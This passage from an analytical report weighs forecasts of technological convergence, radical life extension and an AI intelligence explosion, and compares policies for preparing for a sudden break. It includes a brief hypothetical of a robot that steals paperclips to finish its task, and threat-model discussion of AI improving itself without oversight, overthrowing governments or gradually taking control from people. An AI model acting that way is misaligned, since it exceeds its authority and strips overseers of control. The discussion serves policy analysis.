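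Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder of Insilico, spoke to The Next Web about what it would mean to "add 3 years to everyone's life". A trial could test this directly. If a drug made 67-year-olds three years younger, their death rate would fall by about a quarter. Detecting a difference of that size by the usual statistical standards would require about 380 recorded deaths, which would take some 5,000 volunteers and five years. Rentosertib entered a larger trial in July 2026, but that trial is for patients with pulmonary fibrosis and will test the drug's effect on their lungs.

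## Evidence from forecasts: the predictions of 2002 and those made now

There is no superintelligence or 150-year-old person to study, so people on both sides of the argument rely on forecasts. The deadline for the first NBIC forecasts has now passed. In 2002 Roco and Bainbridge listed twenty benefits and wrote that any of them could arrive within 20 years if people made the right decisions and investments. That puts the deadline in mid-2022.

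### Eight predictions, twenty-four years on

Seven of the predictions below come from that list. The contributors who wrote about cognition hoped for the eighth, reverse engineering of the brain, and proposed a Human Cognome Project to do for the mind what the Human Genome Project was doing for DNA. "Met" means that the benefit was in ordinary use by mid-2022.

| Prediction | Latest position | Verdict |
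|---|---|---|
| Cooperation across distance and language | Google's free service translates more than 240 languages | Met |
| Instant access to information anywhere in the world | 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not | Partly met |
| Control of the genetics of people, animals and crops | Farmers grew about 210 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2024 | Partly met |
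| Far more useful robots and software agents | OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks | Met late, for software |
| Fast brain-machine interfaces that transform work | Neuralink, the best-known company, had 21 people in its trials in January 2026 | Not met |
| Bodies more resistant to ageing | American life expectancy rose from 77 in 2002 to 79 in 2024 | Not met |
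| Machines and buildings made of materials with exactly the desired properties | Of 380,000 stable crystals that Google DeepMind predicted in 2023, laboratories had made 736 | Not met |
| Reverse engineering of the human brain | The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain published by 2024 was a fruit fly's, with 139,255 neurons | Not met |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The prediction about genetics included a "widespread consensus" on the ethics, which does not exist. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned the experiment, and a court later sent him to prison. The first medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a treatment for sickle cell disease, won approval only in November 2023. Software agents arrived a few months after the deadline, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and robots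 are further behind.

Brain-machine interfaces do work. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. But Roco and Bainbridge had expected such devices to transform factories, control cars and ensure military superiority. Progress has been slow even towards medical use. Medical Xpress (2007) reported an expert panel's view that the field was "rapidly approaching first-generation medical practice". Twelve years later the co-chairs of a Royal Society project on neural interfaces still called the technology "very new and very different".

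The prediction about the brain was the furthest off. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also does not explain how a brain works. Biologists have had one for a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 but still cannot fully predict what the worm will do.

### The "if"

Roco and Bainbridge made their forecast conditional on the right decisions and investments, which makes it hard to refute. Whenever a benefit fails to arrive, a defender can reply that governments spent too little. This reply has some merit, because the United States never set up the programme Roco and Bainbridge recommended. *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities* (Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues, 2008), a study for the European Commission, concluded that the NBIC initiative had mainly served to argue for more nanotechnology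 funding and had offered visions where one might have expected roadmaps.

Funding explains rather poorly which of the 2002 predictions came true. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology since 2001, yet homes are still made of brick, timber and concrete. Software agents succeeded with private money, through a method (training very large neural networks on text) that was not in the 2002 plans.

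### Did the fields merge?

The number of fields each prediction depended on better explains the results. Translation, information access and software agents depended overwhelmingly on information technology. The interfaces needed all four fields, and reverse engineering the brain needed at least three. The predictions that combined several fields did worst, although they should have done best if convergence had been the main source of progress.

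The covid vaccines of Moderna and of Pfizer and BioNTech are exceptions, as products of the convergence of biology, computing and nanotechnology in almost the sense Roco and Bainbridge intended. Moderna settled on its design from the virus's genetic sequence alone, two days after Chinese scientists published it, and fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide carry both vaccines into cells. Roco and Bainbridge also correctly predicted bodies more resistant to "biological threats".

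Computer chips are nanotechnology by the 1-to-100-nanometre definition, so a defender of convergence might count every success of software as partly a success of nanotechnology. But chipmakers had been shrinking transistors since the 1960s, and they would have gone below 100 nanometres even if nobody had proposed a merger with biology.

Researchers tried early on to measure convergence directly. Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies* reviewed these attempts and found a clear increase over ten years in publications where the NBIC fields overlap. Scientists seldom used the concept of convergence, which appeared far more often in the work of ethics committees and social scientists. The increase in publications is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because scientific publishing as a whole was growing and the share of overlapping publications may have stayed constant.

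Andler and colleagues also interviewed researchers in the fields concerned. Very little cognitive science dealt with the nanoscale, and few cognitive scientists would have found it relevant to their work, which is a serious problem for the claim of material unity. The experts judged brain and body enhancement to be the areas furthest from realisation. Some researchers paid lip service to the NBIC visions to secure funding, although a few in the cognitive sciences took enhancement seriously as a goal. The experts' ranking from 2008 has held up better than the list from 2002.

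### De Grey's mice

De Grey made a more precise forecast in 2004. He thought public disbelief in life extension would end once scientists took mice of a long-lived strain that had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan and trebled the time they had left. Mice that would have died at three would be treated at two and live to five. The human equivalent is a person who would have died at 84 being treated at 56 and living to 140. De Grey thought the mouse result had a high probability of being achieved within ten years, with focused funding of perhaps $100 million a year, and predicted "pandemonium" when the news came out.

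It did not happen by 2014 and has not happened since. The doubling of remaining life in very old mice, described earlier, started from only nine weeks. In 2023 de Grey's foundation was still beginning experiments towards the goal, using 1,000 mice and a combination of four treatments.

De Grey's condition was not met either. His plan was to repair seven kinds of damage, and his foundation had a few million dollars a year for most of that decade. Much larger sums went to other ageing research, including up to $1.5 billion that Google and the drug company AbbVie committed to a company called Calico in 2014. Strictly speaking, the forecast is untested. I would still count it against him, or at least against his confidence, because he claimed that the plan required no further conceptual breakthroughs, and such a plan should have produced some large partial successes on a smaller budget.

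His more cautious opponents did not do well either. In 2004 Sinclair and other prominent biologists hoped for drugs that would imitate the effects of a restricted diet and lengthen human life by perhaps 20 per cent. GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million in 2008 for the company Sinclair had co-founded to develop them, and closed the company's laboratory five years later. Nobody has yet shown that any drug lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

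### A bet on 150

Experts on ageing still disagree widely about how long people can live. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky, who argues that life expectancy is nearing a limit, disagreed. Each put $150 into a fund that will pay the winner's heirs in 2150, and they doubled the stakes in 2016.

A 2021 statistical forecast by Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery is closer to Olshansky's view. They estimated that somebody will almost certainly break Calment's record of 122 before 2100, but that the chance of anyone reaching 130 by then is about 13 per cent. Their method carries forward the death rates of people who have already lived past 110, so it assumes that nobody will learn to slow ageing, whereas Austad is betting that somebody will.

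Other forecasts of life extension now depend on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress a century of progress in biology into a decade, and that lifespans might double to 150. Amodei called this "on trend" because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that rise came mostly from preventing deaths among the young, so it does not support the prediction of another doubling, which would require slower ageing.

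Slowing ageing is harder because specialists disagree about what it is. In 2024 Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues published a survey of about a hundred people at a conference on ageing, who could not agree on what ageing is, what causes it or when it begins.

### Surveys on an intelligence explosion

AI researchers have answered questions about superintelligence for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported replies from 170 of the 549 people invited (31 per cent). The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence within another 30 years.

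Later surveys put Good's feedback loop to researchers directly. The argument they had to judge was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 352 researchers took part, 21 per cent of those invited, and a subset of them received this question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives their answers:

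| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Researchers' answers are spread almost evenly over the scale, leaning slightly towards doubt, so the median of about an even chance does not mean that researchers in general believe the odds are even. The middle option is also the natural choice for somebody who has no idea.

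*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer stayed in the same bracket in 2022 and 2023. About 15 per cent of those invited to the 2023 survey replied, and 299 respondents answered this question. The median respondent also gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance after thirty years. Most respondents therefore expected a takeoff that Bostrom would call moderate or slow.

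That stability is odd, because the same researchers were quickly changing their minds about dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. A machine that can do every task better than a person could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two answers is hard to defend. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time businesses need to adopt a technology, but they also found that framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

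For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power. Fifteen interviewees distinguished running experiments from having good ideas about which ones to run, and often expected the second to be harder for a machine.

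Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements towards automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident objections proved wrong in their own laboratories. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they must impress investors. One company researcher said that academics who raised the subject feared for their funding.

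The counts are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks, because the response rate was 14 per cent and ten of the 25 participants were recruited through personal networks. People who find the subject silly are also less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The division by employer may have narrowed since then. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously enough to plan for it in their September 2026 paper, include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic as well as senior academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto.

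### Estimates from November 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many leading figures in AI, predicted that by 2030 AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published the same month as his prediction, he gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the revision.

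Ege Erdil, whose work on computer chess produced the lowest central estimate of the returns parameter, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027.

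Patel's forecast of 2030 and Erdil's of 2040 differ partly because they have different targets. Full automation includes physical work, and an AI could match every expert at intellectual work years before robots could replace plumbers. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that probabilities of 20 and 50 per cent are not very far apart, and that either is high enough to need a plan.

Paul Christiano's estimate is more surprising, because he was previously known as the leading advocate of a slow takeoff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano and Erdil know the same public evidence, but Christiano's probability for within one year is higher than Erdil's for within two.

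### The premises that divide the experts

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out what such people disagree about. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the premises behind each one, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the pair settled everything else. The expected shares below show how common each kind of premise was in the arguments themselves.

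| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of roots | Expected | Jobs: share of roots | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How causes work | 40% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% | 48% | 19% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% | 8% | 34% |
| Values | 11% | 17% | 7% | 16% |

Both sides discuss present facts at length, but they disagree mostly about mechanisms and forecasts. One comparison is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and Yampolskiy does not. Settling that disagreement would also resolve four of their others.

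Koçak and colleagues describe the debate over jobs as one of "continuity versus rupture". Optimists argue that new kinds of work have always replaced the old, while pessimists argue that this pattern will fail once machines can think. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist on the continuity side, accepts that his position is conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he defends treating AI like earlier technologies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example one caused by AI that improves itself.

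The guests of one podcast are an unusual sample, and people may conceal their values in public. But Koçak and colleagues also counted premises that speakers left unstated, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. If the result is right, another benchmark score will change few minds, because both sides would accept the score as fact. Evidence about mechanisms would persuade more people, such as a good measurement of whether a shortage of computing power or of researchers limits progress.

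### How much weight to give a date

AI forecasters have a respectable record of predicting measurable quantities about a year ahead. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. In 2026, progress exceeded some careful forecasts within months, including Cotra's.

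Nobody has a comparable forecasting record for superintelligence or radical life extension, and skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to unprecedented events. The few forecasts whose dates have passed did badly. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and de Grey's ten-year forecast for mice passed its deadline in 2014 without being met. Most of the other forecasts are for dates still in the future, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

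Forecasts of small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute on human extinction by 2100. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent said 5 per cent. When asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning, the median respondent said about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People whose answers depend that heavily on the format of the question do not have a settled estimate.

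Roco and Bainbridge's 2002 forecasts did well where a trend was already running in a single field, and badly where success needed several sciences to solve hard problems together. By that rough rule, continued rapid gains in software and mathematics are a fairly safe prediction, and someone reaching the age of 150 by any particular date is a poor one. An intelligence explosion falls between the two, because it would come from a single field with a strong trend but also requires a feedback loop that has only begun to operate. Predictions of a specific year for it, whether 2027 or 2040, deserve very little weight. But even the lowest of the November estimates is a one-in-five chance within about two years, and no one now has good enough evidence to call that negligible.

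## What each view implies for preparation

People who agree that an intelligence explosion is likely enough to need a plan can still disagree about what it should include. Defenders of continuity infer that societies can correct mistakes as they appear, while defenders of the break view infer that societies might not recover from the first serious mistake, so safeguards must be in place beforehand. Both inferences need extra premises, so a person can accept either view of history without accepting the policy that usually goes with it.

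### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies. In slides on the paper, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades".

Those who see NBIC as a continuation of past progress expect most errors to happen early, while they do little harm. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners will switch it off and redesign it, and nobody will put such a machine in charge of a power station. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones.

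Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working, at the centre of policy because nobody can foresee every error. In their example of fraudulent emails, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so restricting the model does little good. Spam filters and browser warnings, which engineers developed over decades against human fraudsters, work better. For similar reasons they oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. If thousands of services depended on a few permitted models, one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

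A later version of the argument expects much larger changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues go further than sceptics often do by asking whether regulators could make drug testing faster, perhaps with more computer simulation. They criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. But slow institutions also give people time to notice mistakes, and a reform that brings the benefits sooner shortens that time.

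Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that correction also depends on tracing a harm to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually find the faulty brake, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still argue about what social media has done to its users, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars in this respect and others to resemble social media. They also accept that regulators could act too late if adoption became very rapid, although they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential work.

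The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* objects to an earlier step in the argument, which infers from gradual effects that AI is normal. The objection is limited but sound. Gradual effects in the first years fit both views, because a hyperbolic curve also starts slowly.

A resilient society still needs forecasts. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that a society can prepare without accurate predictions if it has healthy institutions and learns from experience. Bostrom thinks giving up prediction altogether is misguided. A town can build a sea wall without knowing when the next flood will come, but it has to estimate how high the water might rise to decide how high to build the wall.

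### Losing control gradually

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people may fail to correct the result even if every change is slow. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. A government that neglects its citizens loses revenue and may face a strike. As AI takes over more work, that dependence weakens. If most tax revenue came from companies that run AI systems, a government would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

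People might permanently lose control to AI without any single step looking like a mistake, any machine rebelling, or any year being very different from the one before. A firm that replaces its purchasing managers with AI saves money, and its competitors have to follow. Officials use AI to draft rules because the drafts are better. Culture also changes as machines produce more of what people read and watch.

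Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers, many of them highly skilled, may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

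These cases support the prediction that people will resist, but they give less support to the hope that resistance will succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still need people, but the harm is hardest to see then.

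Narayanan and Kapoor list slow dangers of this kind, including concentrated power, inequality and the decline of the free press, among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, but they doubt that these could be existential. Whether they are right depends on whether elections and courts would keep working after most people had lost their economic importance. There is little historical evidence on this, because modern democracies have always depended on their citizens' work.

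### When the first mistake may be the last

Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 that people cannot manage risks to humanity's survival by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. In *Welcome to a world of exponential change* (2006), he wrote about NBIC convergence, where technology was changing the human condition rapidly while human biology stayed much the same, and urged policymakers to plan for both the risks and the benefits. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay, he suggested that past rates of progress might be a poor guide to future progress, because human brain power is arguably the main limit on the rate and machines that supplied more of it would remove that limit.

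In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate what much faster progress could be like by imagining everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

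People would not speed up along with the technology. For decision-makers, it would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables would not speed up either. During the covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration had to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

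MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent machines could solve many of the problems they create, if they do what people want. Spending heavily on a manual search for new drugs, for instance, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. But some dangers would arrive before the machines could help, and treaties take years to negotiate however good the advice is.

Some agreements are also possible only before there is a winner. Suppose China and the United States each think they might win a race to superintelligence. Each could prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so they might agree to share. After the race, the winner would have no reason to share.

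MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before a fire starts. Much of the preparation they recommend would have little downside if no intelligence explosion came. The comparison is weaker for more drastic measures, because insurance covers a fire whatever started it, while a safeguard has to suit the danger. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, putting all advanced AI into one closely watched project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give enormous power to whoever ran the project.

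People who expect a break may not agree on whether to go faster or slower. Many want to delay an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting it sooner, because making some of the software improvements now would leave fewer to arrive all at once later. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) identify considerations that deserve extra weight because of the special features of superintelligence. They present these as directions in which to adjust whatever policy a person favours now, rather than as a complete policy. How far to adjust it remains a matter of judgement.

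Societies may still be able to correct their mistakes after a break in the rate or kind of progress. Nuclear weapons were a break in every sense, but governments have since built institutions to restrain them. Makrehchi infers from cases like this that societies have eventually brought every disruptive technology under new rules. Jedlička warns against survivorship bias here, since people can study only the dangers humanity survived. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, nuclear close calls happen more than once a year on average, equivalent to more than once a decade at the real pace. The nuclear record shows that recovery after a break is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely recovery is.

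### Disruption that arrives before the technology

Expectation alone can cause a break in consequences. De Grey predicted pandemonium at the news of rejuvenated mice, even though he thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and might take a century. He expected people already alive to change their behaviour in the hope of benefiting. They would spend more on ordinary medical care to live until the treatments arrived, and avoid dangerous jobs that others depend on. A 25-year-old firefighter who expects to live for centuries, rather than to 80, risks losing far more than 55 years by entering a burning building, and may resign. De Grey thought such choices could destabilise the world economy, and they could do so even if the treatment later failed in people.

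Jedlička makes the same argument about AI. A technological singularity would be the arrival of some transforming level of machine intelligence, and Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by expecting that arrival. The model is a bank run, in which so many customers expect a bank to fail that their withdrawals make it fail, even if its finances were sound. With AI, the expectation could also defeat itself, since people who fear superintelligence may organise to stop it.

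Expectation is likely to be dangerous when people lose by acting late, as in a bank run, where the last depositors get nothing. Companies and governments that think a rival may reach superintelligence first have a similar reason to hurry. Someone who reads about long-lived mice loses little by waiting a month to see whether other laboratories can repeat the result, so the reaction de Grey feared could build up over years. The first human trial of partial reprogramming caused no upheaval in 2026, but it involved a treatment for damaged optic nerves, a much weaker promise than the one he had in mind.

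Governments can prepare for this kind of break by changing what people expect. The United States has insured bank deposits since 1934, and customers who trust the guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. De Grey similarly proposed that governments set money aside early, so that any period when only some people could get the treatment would be short. Such a promise could calm people years before any treatment was available, but only if they believed it.

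### Pensions, careers and access

Longer lives would strain the same institutions very differently depending on how quickly they came. A man who starts work at 25, retires at 65 and dies at 85 works two years for every year of retirement. Lives could lengthen by two and a half years per decade, the old record pace, or a single treatment could add 30 healthy years.

| | Two and a half years per decade | Thirty years at once |
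|---|---|---|
| Pension age that keeps the balance | Rises by two months a year | Jumps from 65 to 85 |
| Jobs that open through retirement | About a sixth fewer each year | None for 20 years |
| Effect of getting the treatment ten years late | A life about two and a half years shorter | Well over half of those now aged 80 die waiting |

The middle row assumes that everyone works until the pension age. If that age rises by two months a year, only ten months' worth of workers reach it each year, so a sixth fewer jobs open up. If it jumps by 20 years, a doctor about to retire at 65 will stay until she is 85, as will everyone else her age, and a junior doctor hoping for her post will wait two decades. The last row uses the death rates from the earlier calculation of escape velocity.

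De Grey expects retirement benefits to end altogether if the treatments keep working. He argues that pensions support frail people and there would be no frail people left, so governments would gain an enormous windfall. This holds only if the treatments preserve health. If they mostly added years of frailty, pensions and care would cost far more. Even if people stayed healthy, someone who had retired at 66 would still have a legal claim to a pension and might not want to go back to work. Pension funds calculate what they owe by estimating how long members will live, so a convincing trial could leave a fund short of money on paper before any member had lived longer.

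The speed of change matters most for access. De Grey warned in 2004 that violence would follow if only some people could get rejuvenation treatments, as was then the case with AIDS drugs. Miller and Wilsdon (2006) raise the possibility of an "unenhanced" underclass in *Better humans?*. When gains are slow, poorer people can catch up as prices fall, although many will have lost a year or two of life. After a sudden gain, those who have to wait may die before the price falls.

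The case for acting early on life extension is strongest for access to treatment, because the deaths of people waiting for it could not be reversed. The case is much weaker for pensions and careers, because most of the harm to institutions would be reversible. A country that sets the wrong pension age can change it the next year, even after a sudden jump in life expectancy.

### Collingridge's dilemma

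The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Some public-health experts objected within two years, but they could not show what small doses did to the population. By the time researchers produced good evidence of the harm to children, decades later, refineries and engines all over the world depended on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

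Defenders of continuity stress the first half of the dilemma and warn against regulating harms that nobody understands yet, while defenders of the break view stress the second half, that a technology is hard to change once people depend on it. There may be some years in between when the harm is visible and change is still practical, and the length of that period matters more than either half. If the effects of a technology become clear after five years and people come to depend on it after fifteen, they have ten years to act. If everything happens ten times as fast, they have one year, which is less than it takes to negotiate most treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that adoption will not speed up like that, and if they are right, people will still have ten years to act.

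The disagreement affects a common proposal to make AI companies disclose information first and use that evidence to write stricter rules later. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours this order because detailed early laws may accomplish nothing and are hard to repeal. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves hardly any time to write the stricter rules. The objection is fair, because anyone who recommends gathering evidence first must either expect powerful AI later or have a way to act on the evidence very quickly.

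Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A legislature can, for example, pass a law that expires after three years unless renewed. Countries can also agree now on rules that will apply only if a specified event happens later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest such an agreement for resources in space, to take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun. Such agreements let countries negotiate now and delay the burdens of compliance until the event, but everyone has to be able to recognise that it has happened.

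### A worked decision

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of choosing under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there is no record of similar events and no precise model. The earlier finding that answers to the same question differed by a factor of 750,000 supports their argument. A break-even calculation requires less information because it only shows how likely a break would have to be before the best policy changed. A person may be able to judge whether the true probability is above or below that threshold without knowing what it is.

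In the table below, a break means a change too fast for people to correct mistakes after they appear. The numbers are invented. They measure total losses, including those from the policy itself, on a scale where 100 is the harm a break does to an unprepared society.

| Policy | Cost if progress is continuous | Cost if there is a break |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and adapt | 0 | 100 |
| Do both in part | 5 | 55 |
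| Prepare early | 20 | 40 |

Waiting means dealing with harms as they come. Early preparation includes expensive restrictions, such as licences for building advanced models. The mixed policy consists of cheaper steps, such as audits and warning systems, with stricter rules held in reserve. If p is the probability of a break, the expected costs are:

Wait and adapt: 100p

Do both in part: 5 + 50p

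Prepare early: 20 + 20p

Waiting and the mixed policy cost the same when 100p = 5 + 50p, or at a probability of 10 per cent. The mixed policy and early preparation cost the same when 5 + 50p = 20 + 20p, or at 50 per cent. Waiting is therefore best below 10 per cent, the mixed policy between 10 and 50, and early preparation above 50. If an intelligence explosion counted as a break, the mixed policy would be best under Erdil's estimate of about 20 per cent, and early preparation would be best under Kokotajlo's, which is above 50.

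The result depends heavily on the assumed losses. If a break would be ten times as harmful to an unprepared society, 1,000 instead of 100, the first threshold falls from 10 per cent to about half of one per cent. People who think extinction is possible can therefore reject waiting even if they consider a break very unlikely. But if the early restrictions turn out to be the wrong ones, and the loss from a break under early preparation is 60 instead of 40, the mixed policy has a lower expected loss than early preparation at every probability, even if a break is certain.

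Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that compromise works, because some measures that help in one case are harmful in the other. Releasing models openly spreads defensive tools and prevents monopoly, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. A mixture of contradictory measures might leave society almost as exposed as doing nothing. If the mixed policy's loss in the event of a break rises above 85, it is not the best choice at any probability of a break, and the best policy changes directly from waiting to early preparation when that probability reaches 25 per cent.

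Much therefore depends on whether there are partial measures that do not work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many, which they call "no regret" policies, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) adds independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. AI 2027 is Kokotajlo's scenario of rapid takeoff, so people from both camps could agree on this list. These measures are probably cheap enough to resemble the middle row of the table, but nobody has shown that they would nearly halve the harm from a real break, as that row assumes.

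The table also leaves out what a government might learn while it waits. Suppose a government that waits has an even chance of noticing a break in time to limit the cost to 55. Its expected cost in a break falls from 100 to 77.5, and waiting remains the best policy until the probability of a break reaches about 18 per cent, instead of 10. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when warning signs are reliable.

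### Tests for telling the two apart

The forecasting test mentioned earlier is one of five that Makrehchi proposes for whether AI is still developing as earlier technologies did:

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple scaling models still predict performance | Predictions fail abruptly in several fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee the improvements | Systems improve their own training, testing or use without human oversight |
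| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit progress | Artificial data and plentiful computing remove the limits |
| Absorption | Labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

These tests may well give different answers because they cover different kinds of break. Forecasting concerns the rate of progress, self-improvement the kind of progress, and governance and absorption its consequences. Makrehchi accepts a mixed answer and recommends ordinary regulation for most uses of AI, with separate plans for extreme ones. The tests also differ in how much warning they give. The absorption test shows a break only once change has overwhelmed schools and labour markets, which is too late to prepare them.

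The self-improvement test could miss a radical break if people remain part of the process. AI may already have helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, but Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) notes that there is no evidence yet of a cycle that sustains itself without people. If the pace rose tenfold while engineers still approved every change, a strict reading of the test would classify this as continuity.

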